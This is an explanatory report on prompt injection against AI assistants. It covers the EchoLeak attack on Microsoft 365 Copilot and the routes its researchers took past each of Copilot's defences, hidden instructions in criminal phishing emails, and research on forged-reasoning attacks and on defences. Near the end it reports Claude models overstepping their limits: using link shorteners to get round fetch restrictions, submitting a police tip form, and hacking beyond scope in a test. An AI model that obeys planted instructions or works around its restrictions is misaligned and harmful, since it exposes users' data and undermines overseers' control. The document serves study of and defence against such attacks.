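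Google received the report on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. It then added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences held, but its statement gives no figures. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on Google's own product. The confirmation requests probably matter most for the windows, because a user who has just typed "thanks" has an obvious reason to refuse a request to open them. They would not stop an abusive reply, because it involves no action to confirm.

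### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it something, it searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and chats for relevant passages and adds them to its context. Only employees can talk to Copilot, but anyone can put text in an employee's mailbox by sending an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Security used this to steal data from Copilot in its own tests.

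For the attack to work, Copilot must first retrieve the attacker's email from the mailbox. Such search systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim's researchers sent a long one with section headings about everyday office matters such as induction and leave. Each section repeated the same malicious instructions.

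Suppose an employee asks how to arrange a leave of absence. Copilot retrieves the section of the attacker's email with that heading, along with genuine documents that seem relevant. Following the email's instructions, Copilot finds the most sensitive information in its context, attaches it to the web address of an image, and includes the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker's server.

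Microsoft had put several defences along this route, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier was supposed to detect injections before they reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier missed it.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. It did not recognise a less common way of writing the same links, which also worked for images.
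- The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. One approved address, belonging to Microsoft Teams, would fetch material from any other site on request.
- Copilot normally cites the emails it has used. The attacker's email asked the "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

Copilot only searched and answered, as the employee had asked, and the data leaked when the browser displayed the answer. A defence that examined tool calls, like the one He and colleagues built, would have found no suspicious call. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it, which is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy.

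The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and the documents it had just retrieved. But the attacker could not choose the employee's question, so the data exposed depended on what the employee asked and what Copilot found.

Aim Security called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, meaning it works without the victim clicking on anything. Accounts differ on how much the victim has to do. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, one of the company's founders, says that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. In Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the malicious email when the employee asks a question, so the employee has to use Copilot but never has to open the email. Nassi and colleagues call their own attacks "1/2-click" because they also need the victim to do something,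 but only to check meetings or mail, which people do several times a day anyway.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks also got a model to put private data into a link. According to Ravia, however, earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only tightly restricted data, and EchoLeak had neither limitation.

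Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all, partly because it had to explain a new kind of flaw to the right teams. Microsoft published an advisory in June under the number CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to act. It also promised further layers of defence but did not describe them.

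### Criminal emails in 2026

Researchers staged both of those attacks and told the companies before publishing. There is less evidence of criminal use, and much of it concerns attacks on spam filters instead of assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections they saw in real attacks tried to make AI security tools judge an email harmless. If such an attack succeeds, the phishing email is delivered, but the recipient still has to fall for it.

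Their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, calls these attacks "indirect" injections. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" only for emails that try to make an agent do something. Both kinds are indirect under the definitions above.

Some hidden text contains no instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes phishing emails padded with tiny text about harmless subjects, such as sportswear or a love story, so that a filter will classify the whole email as safe. An expert who had seen a few dozen such emails in one week told the site, "We did not see it work". In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used Unicode tag characters, which are invisible on screen but which a model may be able to read. Researchers know these characters as a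 way to hide instructions for AI, but the criminals had put them in the middle of words like "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words. Hidden characters are therefore weak evidence that an email targets an assistant, unless someone decodes them and finds an instruction.

Two reports from October 2026 do describe instructions for assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, covers findings that Barracuda, another email security company, published on 7 October. Its sample looked like ordinary internal mail. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. The email had two ways to succeed:

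- A person who opened it would find an attachment protected by a password, with the password in the message. Security software has trouble inspecting such files. Opening this one would lead to stolen login details or malicious software.
- A person who ignored it might still ask an assistant for a summary of the inbox. The hidden instruction could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent, and so send the person back to it.

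The second route needs only the tool that reads the inbox. The injection changes the assistant's summary, and the employee takes the harmful action. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority to the summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then pay the criminal.

The invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October required the assistant to do more. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to financial controllers that appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of their own company. The emails contained an invoice for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity supplier, a made-up earlier conversation, and a 10% discount that was about to expire. This is an old type of fraud, and a careful controller might well have spotted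 it.

The new part was an instruction that the controller could not see. The criminals wrote it in the same invisible characters that Microsoft had described and hid them in a tiny block of white text. The instruction was to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the victim's company, which the criminals seem to have worked out by researching each target. If the controller's assistant could forward mail, a routine request to sort the inbox might have been enough to trigger the instruction. The accounts department would then have received the invoice from inside the company, apparently with the controller's approval.

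A rule against sending mail to strangers would not have stopped this, because both the sender and the recipient were insiders. Nothing confidential would have left the company either. The criminals wanted the controller's name on the forwarded message, and only an agent with access to the controller's mailbox could supply it.

Neither Trent nor Mascellino mentions a victim of the hidden instructions. Sublime Security tested the invoice email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the injection and advised the user to report it. Repeating an instruction in a summary shows that a model processed it, but is not evidence that the model would forward the email. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign it reported was. Together, the reports show that criminals have started to try this attack, but not whether they have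 gained anything from it.

### What exposes a calendar or an inbox

Inboxes and calendars are useful partly because strangers can write to them, though users can limit this to some extent for calendars. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. Google also warns that the setting for known senders may reveal to others that they are not in the user's contacts, which gives people a reason to avoid it. Nor does that setting protect against attackers the user knows, such as a jealous spouse or a boss who wants to know where an employee is.

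When a user asks an assistant about the week's meetings, every title for that week enters the context, even that of a strange invitation the user could ignore. Copilot is more selective because it retrieves content by relevance, but EchoLeak's headings show that an attacker can make an email seem relevant. The user might never have opened that email. BizTech Magazine's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with a Barracuda executive, raises the concern that assistants now summarise, route or act on emails before an employee has read them in full.

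Some assistants process incoming messages without being asked. Nassi and colleagues point to Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as messages arrive. A stranger can therefore choose when the model receives their text by sending the phone a message. Nassi and colleagues expect attacks on such systems to need no action from the user, not even a question about the day's meetings.

Attackers can also steal data through the same assistant. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three almost by definition, because the mailbox contains both private data and malicious text, and data can be sent out by email. The trifecta explains theft, but some of the harms in these cases were of other kinds. Opening a window or deleting a meeting requires only malicious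 text and a tool that can perform the action.

Data can also leak through features that people don't usually think of as tools for sending it. Gemini leaked meeting titles by opening a web page, and Copilot leaked documents by putting an image in its answer. The Copilot attack, EchoLeak, would still have worked if Microsoft had removed every tool that could send email.

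## Why models take content for commands

In some of these attacks, the planted text imitated something with more authority. The calendar title that opened the window ended like the start of a user's message, and Invariant Labs' WhatsApp message caused no leak until its opening imitated the end of a chat record. Both texts still had the tool label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that imitation works because a model judges who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label. In the resulting mistake, which the paper calls role confusion, the model gives a stranger's order the user's authority because it sounds like a user's request.

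### Knowing the source and recognising the attack

Suppose a web page contains a hidden order to send Alice's password file to a stranger, and her assistant ignores it. The assistant may have done so because the order came from a web page, which has no authority to give orders, or because its training included many attacks that asked for password files. Ye and colleagues call the first case role perception and the second attack memorisation.

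Alice sees the same result whether the model relies on role perception or memorisation, but only role perception protects her from a new kind of attack, because the order still comes from a web page however the attacker rewords it. Memorisation works only while the order resembles earlier ones. Many of the defences that He and colleagues tested have this weakness.

Memorisation also interferes with legitimate requests. A model that reacts to the content of an order may not readily comply when Alice herself asks it to copy the password file to her backup.

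### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should work only if the model misjudges where a piece of text came from. Models normally act on the conclusions of their own chain of thought, so they had another AI model write passages in the style of the target's chain of thought, arguing that a forbidden action was allowed. They put these passages where an outsider could write, such as in a user's message or on a web page.

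The chat test used 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. The models complied with 0–4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning attached, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%.

The agent test was closer to the attacks on Gemini and Copilot. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of secret keys, and its task was to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden order to upload the file. The researchers counted any attempt to send the file as a success, even if the upload failed. Over 100 attacks per model, the order alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on the other models. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model.

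Forged arguments that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). A model that treated the argument as a stranger's would presumably have rejected the absurd ones. Style mattered far more. Rewording the passages to keep the argument but remove the typical style of the model's reasoning cut the average success rate across models in the chat test from 61% to 10%.

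They also changed parts of the style separately. Normalising the clipped sentence structure cut the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing a two-word phrase cut it to 42%. They attribute these figures to gpt-oss-20b but report a rate above 80% for that model elsewhere. The exact sizes of the drops are therefore uncertain.

### How the role probes work

A model that obeys a planted instruction may have misidentified its source, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. The model's behaviour looks the same either way, so Ye and colleagues examined its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some property from those numbers.

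Training a probe on real conversations would not separate label from style, because text with the user label nearly always sounds like a user. The researchers avoided this as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, that were not conversations.
2. They put each passage inside each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical, so only the label could explain a difference in the activations.
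3. They ran the model on all 1,250 sequences and recorded the activations for the words of the passage, leaving out the label itself.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
5. They applied the classifier to real dialogue, which it had never seen.

For a token with activation h, the classifier (a multinomial logistic regression) gives each role r a probability:

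`P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)`

The weights w and the constants b come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness".

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness. With all the labels removed, it still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a single user label, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its Userness was only 2%. The probe had learned only what labels do to activations, so these scores suggest that the style of reasoning produces much the same internal pattern as the reasoning label.

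One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations with four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This time they put users' messages under the tool label, as in an indirect injection. The messages scored 76–88% for Userness and less than 20% for the tool role.

The scores also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers put the same order to steal a file in 212 different frames. Some frames stated that the user had written the order, and others imitated other models' label markers. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the order's Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Higher Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the frame claimed. In their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness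 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). For the forged reasoning in the chat test, success rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased.

### Whether confusion is the cause

The rewording test is an experiment, so it is good evidence that style affects whether an injection succeeds. It is weaker evidence that style works by confusing the model about the source, because rewording may also change other things, such as how forceful the passage sounds. A frame that attributes an order to the user might also raise both the probe's score and the model's compliance without one causing the other. Settling this would require changing the model's internal representation of the source while leaving the text alone, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

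They also write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. This is probably too strong. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports probes that distinguish instructions from data even when the usual link between role and formatting is reversed. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, was about 0.92, against 0.51 for a baseline that used only surface features. The model's activations therefore contain some information about a sentence's role, though it may have too little influence on what the model does.

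Attempts to reuse the role probes have had mixed results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to detect injections in Qwen and Gemma models and reported AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82 in what it calls an exploratory test. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, got better results by training probes on conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated clean text from impersonations almost perfectly. The software that runs a model has the true label of every message, so it can raise an alarm when a probe classifies part of a tool result as user text. However, the probes cannot detect an injection that succeeds without impersonating anyone.

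### Style, structure and newer models

Edelman and colleagues also explain why models might learn the wrong rule. The real markers around a message are special tokens, which outside text cannot contain if the software handles it properly. A model could identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role named after that token. In ordinary training data, however, text with the user label also sounds like a user, so a rule based on style gives the same answers. A rule that accepts anything resembling a marker does too, and the three rules give different answers only when someone writes text to exploit the differences.

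To see which cues models use, the researchers asked them whether a given snippet came from a tool result. Some conversations used a misleading style, and others put imitation markers around neutral text. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with style than with markers. Models therefore use both cues, in different proportions, although Ye and colleagues' account might suggest that they use only style. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of cue did little to protect it from the other.

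In simulated tasks involving email, calendars, documents, bank accounts and heating, attacks that combined both cues succeeded more than 95% of the time on every recent commercial model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same harmless pool, so the test measures impersonation rather than willingness to do harm.

A second test, using the AgentDojo environment, included openly malicious tasks. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29% of them when the user asked and 30% when they arrived in a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 50% and 48%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 35% and 22%. In both tests, the attacker could insert any characters. A product that strips imitation markers, as OpenClaw does, would block part of the attack.

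The closest replication of the forged-reasoning test on newer models is *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents to summarise a business document containing a planted task, which was either to open a connection that leaked secrets or to add a backdoor to a code repository. Neither MiniMax-M2.5 nor GLM-5.2 ever carried out the task when the document presented it as ordinary instructions to the reader.

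When the attack presented the task in the style of MiniMax's own reasoning, inside reasoning markers, MiniMax leaked the secrets in 42% of runs and added the backdoor in 50%. Without the markers, these rates fell to 8% and 10%, so style alone was much less effective here. The attack worked less often on GLM-5.2, which leaked the secrets in 16% of runs and never added the backdoor when the task was written in its own style and placed inside markers.

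Illendula and colleagues point out a problem with this comparison. They copied the planted reasoning from what each model wrote when openly asked to do the tasks, so the text also contained a plan that suited that model, which may account for part of the effect. But Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found some independent support for the idea that models are poor at recognising their own reasoning. The models they tested were only modestly accurate at detecting edits to their own reasoning, and did about as well with other models' reasoning.

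Models can also give labels little weight when nobody is attacking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction was delivered. The Qwen models usually broke a company policy at the start of the system message when later instructions conflicted with it. The gpt-oss models usually followed the policy if they acted at all. But in tasks about choosing tools and writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it came in the real system or developer message than when it came in a user message that merely described it as the company's policy. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a plain statement about who is speaking can influence a model more than the actual label.

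### Marking data inside the model

These models have to infer the role of each word from the text around it. In a standard model, a word starts with the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) whether it is in Alice's request or Bob's email. The 2026 paper *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* argues that such designs cannot prevent every injection. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model.

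*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each word two embeddings. A word keeps its usual embedding, e, when it appears in an instruction and gets a rotated version, R·e, when it appears in data. The rotation R takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The software chooses the version based on the channel the text came through, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the text. The researchers trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

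The test of separation came from an earlier study, in which Zverev had found that no model reliably kept instructions and data apart. The test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. Rotation raised the scores of six models by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models trained with ordinary markers. The average attack success rate fell from 15% to 5% on one test of indirect injection and from 45% to 36% on another.

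In a kind of experiment missing from the work on role confusion, Zverev and colleagues also left the planted instruction in the data but gave its words the embeddings for instructions. The models then followed the same text almost twice as often. This shows that an internal mark of a text's source can affect whether a model obeys it, at least in a model built to use such a mark. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange, without the repeated tool calls of an agent.

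Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and restrict what the model can draw on. A model combines information from different positions in the text through attention, which scores how relevant position j is to position i. Zhang and colleagues add a term for the origins r of the two positions:

`score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)`

The first part is the usual calculation, based on content. B is strongly negative when i belongs to the user or the model and j belongs to an untrusted source, so the model largely ignores the untrusted text. Three sets of attacks unlike those in training succeeded at most 0.05% of the time against four small models. Attacks optimised with full access to one of the models succeeded less than 2% of the time. When the researchers set B to zero in that model, the success rate on the three sets rose to between 68% and 90%.

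The restriction applies to everything from an untrusted source, including the facts the user needs. In the training examples, only the planted sentence had the untrusted label, while the document around it counted as trusted. Software that fetches Bob's email can't identify the planted sentence, so it would have to mark the whole email as untrusted. Alice's assistant would then have trouble finding out what time Bob suggested for lunch.

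## How injection differs from ordinary input errors

An input error is wrong, missing or misleading input that nobody designed to change the agent's behavior. For example, Alice's assistant may take the time of her lunch from an email in which Bob mistyped it. Alice may find it hard to tell such an error from an attack, because in both cases the assistant reads outside text and then does something she didn't want. The difference matters because some of the usual remedies for errors don't stop an attacker, and a few make the attack easier.

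### Seven ways to spoil a lunch

Suppose Alice again asks the assistant to book lunch with Bob at the time he suggested. Here are seven things that could go wrong.

| What happens | Did anyone intend the effect? | Does the text claim authority over the assistant? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob means 1.30 but types 12.30 | No | No | A fact |
| The assistant relies on an old invitation that Bob has since replaced | No | No | A fact |
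| Bob forwards an email in which a colleague had left a to-do note about sending the budget to finance | No | No, although it is phrased as an order | The goal, if the assistant acts on it |
| The company behind the assistant has one rule to confirm every booking and another never to interrupt the user over routine ones | No | Yes, and rightly | How the assistant pursues the goal |
| The calendar tool returns Wednesday's events instead of Thursday's | No | No | A fact |
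| A rival of Alice's, posing as Bob's office, writes that lunch has moved to 2.30 | Yes | No, although it claims to come from Bob | A fact |
| A stranger's email contains an order to forward Alice's mail, made to look like a request from her | Yes | Yes, falsely | The goal |

The mistyped time, the old invitation and the faulty calendar tool all give the assistant false information about the lunch. The assistant still tries to do what Alice asked, and even a model that followed instructions perfectly would make the same booking. The contradictory policies contain no false information, and both come from a principal. OpenAI's chain of command settles many conflicts by rank or date, but it can't settle this one if both rules are in the same developer message, so the company has to rewrite them.

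The rival's false time is an attack but not a prompt injection, because it gives the agent false information rather than an instruction. A human secretary could have fallen for it too. An altered-data attack, by contrast, relies on a planted instruction.

The difference between injection and an ordinary input error is small here, since the rival could equally have written "please move lunch to 2.30", and the assistant would have made the same booking. How much Alice left to Bob limits the damage. She let him choose the time, so someone who impersonates him can choose it too and make her miss the lunch. Bob had no say over her mail, so posing as him shouldn't give the rival access to it.

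### Intent and authority

Hostile intent is the most obvious difference between an attack and an error, but it is not enough to make something an injection. Someone wrote the planted command to turn the assistant against Alice, while the mistyped time was an accident. The false time also came from an adversary, yet it was not an injection.

The assistant can also fail in the same way with no adversary present. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an article about prompt injection that quotes a real attack as a warning. If the assistant carries out the quoted order, it makes the same tool calls as it would if a criminal had sent those words. The stray to-do note is a milder example of such an accidental command. Neither case is prompt injection as defined here, because nobody attacked Alice, although not every definition requires an attacker. A log of the run would not be enough to tell an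 accident from an attack, because an investigator would also need to know who wrote the text and why.

Borrowed authority comes closer to describing what goes wrong inside the agent. Neither the criminal nor the person who wrote the article has the right to direct Alice's assistant, but in both cases the model acts as though the words came from someone who does. The model doesn't make this mistake with the mistyped time, because Bob was entitled to propose a time.

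Attack texts don't always claim authority, however. He and colleagues found that some succeed by looking like routine work. The distinguishing feature therefore has to be the authority the model gives the text, whatever the text claims. This criterion covers accidental commands as well as planted ones. It identifies the fault in the model, but showing that somebody exploited it requires evidence of intent.

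### Commands that nobody planted

Ordinary documents are full of orders meant for someone else, such as editors' comments and reminders between colleagues. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a benchmark called DistractionIF to measure how well models ignore them. Each test item came about as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 13 tasks, such as translating a text or extracting the names and dates in it.
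2. They drew three stray instructions at random from a pool of about 40. Typical ones were to answer in JSON (a data format), to keep to a word limit or to write for a child.
3. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a realistic document with the three instructions worked in as asides, notes or leftover interface text. It also wrote an ideal answer and five yes-or-no questions for marking.
4. The model under test received the task and the document in one message, or the document first and the task afterwards, or the task in the system message and the document from the user.
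5. GPT-4o marked the answer. To pass, a model had to do the task, ignore all three stray instructions and keep the right format.

In one item, the model has to extract names, places and times from a report on a server failure. Below the report, one colleague asks for very short lines that fit a phone screen, another mentions a style guide for Python code, and a manager wants a numbered list for a presentation. A model fails if it returns the right names but puts them in a numbered list.

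The main result comes from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) passed an average of 66% of the items across the three arrangements, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as models grow.

The strict marking may exaggerate the fall. If a model met each of the five criteria independently and equally often, a 66% pass rate would correspond to 92% on each criterion, and 37.6% would correspond to 82%. The largest model would still have ignored most of the stray instructions, but it would have failed to do so about twice as often as the smallest.

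Su and colleagues think larger models read too much structure into a document. Such a model picks out what seems to be the real text and treats the notes around it as requirements. To test this, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. They took the 131 items on which the largest model had failed every criterion, and had six smaller Qwen3 models score its bad answers alongside the ideal ones:

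`robustness margin = perplexity of bad answer / perplexity of ideal answer`

A high ratio means that the model assigns the bad answer a much lower probability than the ideal one. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the bad answers, and Gemini wrote the ideal ones. The ratio may be lower for the bigger Qwen3 models partly because they write in a similar way to the largest one. Bad answers from an unrelated model would make a fairer test.

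An older explanation of inverse scaling implies that the trend could reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some tests contain an easier "distractor task" that resembles the real one. Small models can't do either task and answer more or less at random, larger models do the distractor task, and still larger models may do the real one, so performance would follow a U-shaped curve as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt made the curve U-shaped or flat on every inverse-scaling task tested with Google's PaLM models.

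DistractionIF only partly fits this account. The smallest model tested did well, perhaps because it did not recognize the notes as instructions, which is a poor basis for security. There is also some sign that performance recovers in the largest models. Reasoning before answering made the ordinary Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, perform worse. It improved all three models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but Su and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of this design from that of size. The commercial models they tested generally did better than the open ones, though none resisted every distraction. All the models date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for the strongest ones now in use.

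Reinforcement learning on 2,000 items also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate, from 54% to 66% when the task and document were in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system message. Its scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose slightly. But the training and test items came from the same generator, so the model may have learned to recognize the usual kinds of stray note more than it learned to treat sentences according to their source.

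Su and colleagues describe the stray instructions as harmless, and most are, but some are orders to ignore everything above or false claims to have the highest priority. One document is a ghost story interrupted by a fake system message ordering a reset. When the task is in the system message, GPT-4o's instructions even describe such overrides as attacks. This overlap with attacks is a weakness in a benchmark of innocent noise, but it also shows how hard it is to judge intent from wording.

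### The average email and the worst one

The chance that Bob makes a typing error doesn't depend on how much harm the error would do. He is as likely to mistype the time of a casual lunch as that of an important meeting, and most of his errors do Alice little harm. An attacker, however, can try hundreds of wordings on a private copy of the same assistant and send Alice only the one that works best.

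Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant does something harmful after reading email x. Reliability and security then depend on different properties of f:

`average failure rate = mean of f(x) over ordinary mail`

`worst-case failure rate = largest f(x) over all the mail a stranger could write`

A low average error rate does not limit how badly the assistant can fail on the worst email, because that email may be one that nobody would write by accident. Suppose the assistant processes 10,000 emails, ten of which contain the same planted command. If it handles all the ordinary emails correctly but obeys the command all ten times, it is right 99.9% of the time and the attack success rate is 100%.

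Selection explains why an attack can do much more harm than an average error, but it isn't what makes something an attack. A company that tests many versions of its newsletter and keeps the one with the most replies might end up with wording that AI assistants treat as an urgent order, although nobody at the company wanted that. A criminal, meanwhile, may send the first text that comes to mind.

### Repeated attempts

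An attacker who can't find a reliable text can use an unreliable one many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

`P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that cut p to 0.1% would lower this to about 10%, but an attacker could bring it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100, at little extra cost.

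The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. If the assistant gets 1% of bookings wrong, Alice has a 63% chance of at least one wrong booking in 100. She can tolerate that because about 99 of the 100 lunches still go ahead. But the attacker loses almost nothing on each failure, and a single success may yield the whole mailbox.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 1% of attack texts always work on Alice's assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks a new text each time has a 63% chance. A version of the formula that doesn't need the assumption uses a separate probability for each attempt:

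`P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)`

Here pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. If the attacker keeps resending the same text, pᵢ falls, because each failure is evidence that the text doesn't work. If the attacker learns from the failures and revises the text, pᵢ can rise. Suppose pᵢ is 1% for the first 50 attempts and the attacker then finds an approach that works 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 95%. Detection lowers the attacker's overall chance by limiting the number of attempts. For example, if an alarm leads Alice to block the sender after ten emails, k falls to ten.

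### Adapting to a defence

Bob's typing doesn't change when Alice installs a program that checks dates, so the program keeps catching the same share of his errors. But an attacker who learns of a defence can look for a way around it. Willison (2026) describes an example from July. Claude's chat service can draw on memories of a user's past conversations and can also open web pages, so an attacker might try to get it to put private information into a web address. Anthropic therefore allowed the tool that opens pages to use only the exact addresses that the user had typed or that a companion search tool had returned, so it would refuse an address with Alice's secrets added to the end. Willison had been impressed by this design, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a flaw in it and got Claude to leak private information.

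Because attackers can adapt to a check, its past success is weaker evidence that it will keep working against them than against ordinary errors. Some attacks never adapt, though, such as a planted email whose wording stays the same no matter how many updates Alice's assistant receives. An agent can also adapt to a restriction without any attacker, if the restriction blocks its task.

### When the agent exceeds its task

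An agent overreaches when it pursues a task from its principal by means that the principal did not allow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases that the company had found by October into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
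- It worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data.
- It used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

The agent used link shorteners to get around a limit even though no adversary had told it to. Someone who saw only the evasion might reasonably suspect a planted instruction.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping, but it is still pursuing the principal's goal. This is not an injection by He and colleagues' test. When Claude uses a link shortener to finish its research, it makes the call because of the task it received, not because of something it read along the way.

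The description of persistence fits the false tip less well. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police had put up the form for real witnesses, and nobody had tried to make an AI system use it. The fault lay in a very open task and in the model's judgement of what that task allowed.

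Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so there is no rate to compare with an attack success rate. A rate does exist for one much more provocative test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would overreach during everyday tasks, because the test asked it to break into a network.

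The amount of harm does not distinguish errors from attacks either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. That false statement was an ordinary input error from a party entitled to instruct the models, and it contributed to worse harm than most of the injections described so far.

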